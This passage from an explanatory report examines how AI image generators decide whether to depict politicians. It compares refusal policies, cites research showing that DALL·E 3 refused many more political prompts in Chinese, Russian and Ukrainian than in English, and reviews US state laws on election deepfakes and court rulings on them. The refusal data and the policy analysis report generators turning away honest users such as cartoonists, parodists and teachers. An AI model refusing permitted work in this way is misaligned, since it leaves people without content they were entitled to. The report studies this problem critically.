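| Ban candidates near elections | Cartoon | Refusal | Refusal |
| Allow only non-photorealistic depictions | Cartoon | A cartoon ad | A drawing |
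| Judge by deceptive purpose | Cartoon | Depends on the guess about purpose | Depends on the guess about purpose |

**Banning all public figures** was OpenAI's approach before March 2025. It is the easiest of the four to enforce, because software can match names and famous faces regardless of what the picture is for. But it turns away all three honest users and would still miss a fake with no famous face, such as the invented Swift fans in Trump T-shirts. It also requires someone to decide who counts as a public figure.

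**One option is to ban depictions of candidates near elections.** The best argument for this rule is that opponents would otherwise have too little time to reply, which is the reason Meta gives for blocking new political ads in the last week of a campaign. But the rule would block criticism of Whitlock in the month when voters have the most use for it, while still allowing depictions of the president, who holds more power, all year. A company would also need to know who is standing in every election, and ElevenLabs has struggled to keep track of candidates for one list of voices. A generator can enforce the ban only when someone makes a picture, so a forger could make the fake a few weeks early and post it during the ban.

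**Allowing only non-photorealistic depictions** serves the cartoonist fully and the editor fairly well. Newspapers have long printed sketches from courtrooms that don't admit cameras, and a drawing of the inquiry doesn't suggest that a photographer was in the room. The rule works least well for the parody ad, because the joke depends on looking like a real campaign ad. It also allows misleading illustrations, such as the one of Swift as Uncle Sam. It has no obvious equivalent for sound, so it wouldn't settle what to do with Kohls's video, where the invented part was the voice.

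Google's policy comes close to judging requests by whether their purpose is deceptive. That rule would rightly allow all three requests and forbid a fake endorsement, but it is hard to apply. If the generator asks what the parody ad is for, a comedian and a fraudster can both answer "a joke". The news illustration is honest only with a caption, which the editor adds after the image is generated.

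People with far more information than a filter also find purpose hard to judge. Candidates complained to Montana's election regulator about Bartel's mailers, and the regulator decided the mailers were satire. *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), a press release from Bartel's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, dates that decision to 20 August, after the primaries.

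The rule against photorealism leads to the least serious mistakes for these three users, because each of them still gets a picture. OpenAI applies a narrow version of this rule when it stylizes certain election scenes.

### Uneven refusals

A rule that looks neutral can still affect some users more than others. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, found large differences between countries in what DALL·E 3 would draw. They wrote 280 short prompts about everyday subjects, such as a living room, with 20 prompts in each of 14 areas, including politics. They then translated the prompts and added a place, covering 31 combinations of language and place. For example, the prompts about Italy were in Italian and ended with "in Italy".

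Researchers ran the prompts through DALL·E 3 in January 2025, retrying refused prompts up to five times. Nearly all the refusals concerned politics.

| Language and place | Political prompts refused by DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|
| Chinese, China | 72% |
| Chinese, Taiwan | 66% |
| Ukrainian, Ukraine | 52% |
| Russian, Russia | 50% |
| English, four countries | Under 17% each |

With only 20 prompts per place, the refusal rates are imprecise. If a generator refuses 14 out of 20, the Wilson formula gives a range of 48% to 85%, and for 3 out of 20 the range is 5% to 36%. The gap between China and the English-speaking countries is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The figures for Russia and Ukraine are less certain, since 10 out of 20 gives a range of 30% to 70%.

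A country's level of democracy doesn't fully explain the pattern. Taiwan holds competitive elections, but its users met nearly as many refusals as users asking about China. Language and place changed together in most of these comparisons, so the filter may have reacted to either one. AlgorithmWatch saw a hint of the same problem in 2024, when nearly all of its 40 failed requests were in German. Either way, a Taiwanese teacher preparing a lesson on elections would have had far more trouble with DALL·E 3 than an Australian teacher.

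Newer systems did better than DALL·E 3. Urman and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026 and found that it refused no more than 20% of prompts in any subject area, and that refusal rates did not differ greatly between places. Its refusals mostly concerned policing, immigration and politics. Google's Imagen 4 refused no prompts. The comparison is imperfect because the team requested five images per prompt from DALL·E 3 and only one from each newer system. The prompts described general situations, so the results may not apply to requests that name a politician.

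Such tests depend partly on what companies disclose. xAI's generator also rewrites prompts before generating images, but around March 2026 the company stopped returning the rewritten text, just before the researchers planned to collect it.

None of this shows whether generators favor one party. OpenAI tests its models for bias in how they respond to political topics, but its election page describes no equivalent test for pictures. An outside auditor could check for bias in pictures by requesting the same scenes with politicians from different parties, matched by office and fame. The auditor would need about 290 requests per party to detect a difference between refusal rates of 20% and 30%, with the same confidence and power as in the voting example. The Tow Center's test included fifteen people, which is far too few for this comparison.

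Even a large test could be hard to interpret. If more Democrats than Republicans joined OpenAI's opt-out list, ChatGPT would refuse more often to draw Democrats, even if its filters were unbiased. A ban on insulting pictures could also affect one party more if its supporters made more of them.

### What California tried to ban

In autumn 2026 the United States had no federal rules on AI in elections, and state laws showed no consensus, according to Shapanka in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*. The most important ruling so far concerns AB 2839, one of the laws Kohls challenged.

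California's AB 2839 applied to people who knowingly distributed deceptive election material with malice. It covered the 120 days before an election and sometimes the 60 days after it, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. It banned realistic fakes of candidates and elected officials that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral chances. It also banned fakes of ballots, voting machines and election officials that were likely to undermine confidence in the result. Satire was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer. Anyone who received the material could sue, even if it had not harmed them.

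Judge John Mendez blocked the law in October 2024 and struck it down on 29 August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). His reasoning ran as follows:

1. The law singled out speech by its subject and its truth. It also punished fakes that hurt a candidate while ignoring fakes that helped one, which is discrimination by viewpoint.
2. False speech has constitutional protection unless it fits an established exception such as defamation or fraud. AB 2839 went beyond both, because it required only likely harm and let almost anyone sue.
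3. The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American free-speech law. The state must have a compelling interest and must use the least restrictive means of pursuing it.
4. California did have a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. Mendez cited the Biden robocall among the evidence.
5. California had less restrictive means available, including existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright, narrower bans, and fact-checking.

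Mendez also found the law too vague. He suggested that a narrower one might survive if it covered only speech that actually interferes with voters or intimidates them, or only false statements about when, where and how to vote. Such a law would probably cover the Biden robocall, but it would not cover Ken Paxton's ad showing Talarico rewriting the Bible. Mendez also suggested letting only candidates who had suffered real harm sue, and Talarico might be able to sue under that kind of law.

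Even if fully enforced, AB 2839 would have done little about fake endorsements. Swift is neither a candidate nor an elected official, so the main ban did not cover a fake of her backing Trump. A fake of Whitlock endorsing a Senate candidate would help that candidate, but a court would have had to decide whether it also harmed the rival's chances.

The other law that Kohls challenged, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election. Mendez struck it down on 5 August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute says the challengers defend the ruling partly under Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from most liability for what users post.

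California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, does not appear to have ruled as of early December.

### Hawaii, Minnesota and Montana

Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's Act 191 for similar reasons on 30 January 2026. For about nine months of each election year, from February until the general election, the law banned recklessly distributing deceptive election ads that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes Park's finding that a ban based on "risk" leaves speakers to guess what is legal and lets officials apply their own biases. Park also thought Hawaii hadn't shown that its existing laws were inadequate. The challengers had pointed to one that already covers false reports that a candidate has withdrawn, like the one about Catherine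 Connolly in Ireland.

Minnesota's law, passed in 2023, has lasted longer, but no court has yet decided whether it is constitutional. It makes it a crime to knowingly distribute deceptive synthetic media within 90 days of an election in order to influence voters. Two challenges have stalled on procedure:

- **Kohls v. Ellison.** Kohls and a Republican state representative, Mary Franson, sued in September 2024. On 9 February 2026 an appeals court refused to suspend the law because Franson had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court agreed that she had standing, meaning enough at stake to sue, as Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026) reported.
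- **X Corp. v. Ellison.** Elon Musk's social network sued in 2025. That July, the court put X's constitutional claims on hold but let it argue that Section 230 overrides the state law, according to *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). On 3 December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino turned down X's request for an early ruling, because X hadn't shown that the law could harm it (Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* lists the decision). X amended its complaint. In September 2026 the state asked the judge to dismiss that version too, arguing that X still faced no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

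X's difficulty arises because the law, as FindLaw explains, allows charges against users who spread deepfakes but not against the platform itself. The law therefore remained enforceable through the midterms without a court testing it against the standard that California's law failed to meet.

Montana's law is milder. It requires a disclaimer on AI ads that run in the 60 days before an election and depict a candidate or party in order to injure their reputation or deceive voters, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). On 16 September 2026 Judge Susan Watters barred the state from enforcing it, but only against the two plaintiffs, Bartel and his political committee, which planned more AI ads for the general election. Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that the judge thought the plaintiffs had good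 reason to fear prosecution after the complaints in the primaries.

### Who the laws bind

OpenAI supports the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 1213), a federal bill that is still pending. As OpenAI describes it, the bill covers only content about federal candidates, so it would not protect Whitlock in her race for governor. It would probably also have to pass strict scrutiny, because it regulates political speech by its content.

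| Law or bill | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | People and groups that distribute | A judge struck it down; appeal pending |
| California AB 2655 | Large platforms | A judge struck it down; appeal pending |
| Hawaii Act 191 | People and groups that distribute | A judge struck it down |
| Minnesota's 2023 law | People and groups that distribute | In force; two lawsuits |
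| Montana's 2025 law | People and groups that run ads | In force, except against two plaintiffs |
| S. 1213 | People and groups that distribute | Pending in Congress |

None of these would require the maker of a generator to refuse a request. If someone used ChatGPT to make a fake Whitlock endorsement and posted it, that person, not OpenAI, would be in legal trouble. Supporting S. 1213 therefore commits OpenAI to little, though the bill would also apply to people who make fakes with open-weight models, whom no company's filter can stop.

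States have targeted the makers of these tools more directly over sexual images. Minnesota has a separate new law that lets officials fine companies whose AI tools create nudes of real people. xAI sued, but a federal judge declined to suspend the law during the case, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). A commentator on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought this law would be easier to defend than California's because it doesn't restrict political speech.

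### Why a company may refuse what a state may not ban

*Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (Munshi, 2025) explains that the First Amendment limits governments, so OpenAI is probably free to decide what people may make with its products. OpenAI could stop Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. as soon as his estate objected. A state that banned disrespectful videos of King would have to show that the videos fit an exception to First Amendment protection, such as obscenity or defamation, because the Supreme Court held in 2012 that falsity alone doesn't remove that protection.

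Courts would probably strike down several company rules if a legislature enacted them. Midjourney bans all campaign images, even honest ones. Microsoft bans demeaning pictures of individuals but not flattering ones, and Mendez objected to the same kind of one-sidedness in AB 2839.

There is a good reason to treat companies differently from states. A state can fine or jail people, and its laws apply to every tool they use, while someone whom ChatGPT refuses can try Grok, use an open-weight model or draw the picture by hand. But a large company's rules can still affect a lot of speech. People make so many images with OpenAI's tools that a change to one filter may stop more political pictures than Hawaii's law ever did. Hawaii also had to defend its law in public, with expert evidence, before a judge who could overturn it, whereas a comedian whose request ChatGPT refuses may not learn which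 rule the request broke.

A state could try to fix this by requiring companies to draw politicians on request, but that might violate the First Amendment too. *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*, in the newsletter aiforlawyers, interprets the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* as protecting platforms' freedom to decide what content they carry. Courts would still have to settle whether a generator's refusal to make a picture is the same kind of decision.
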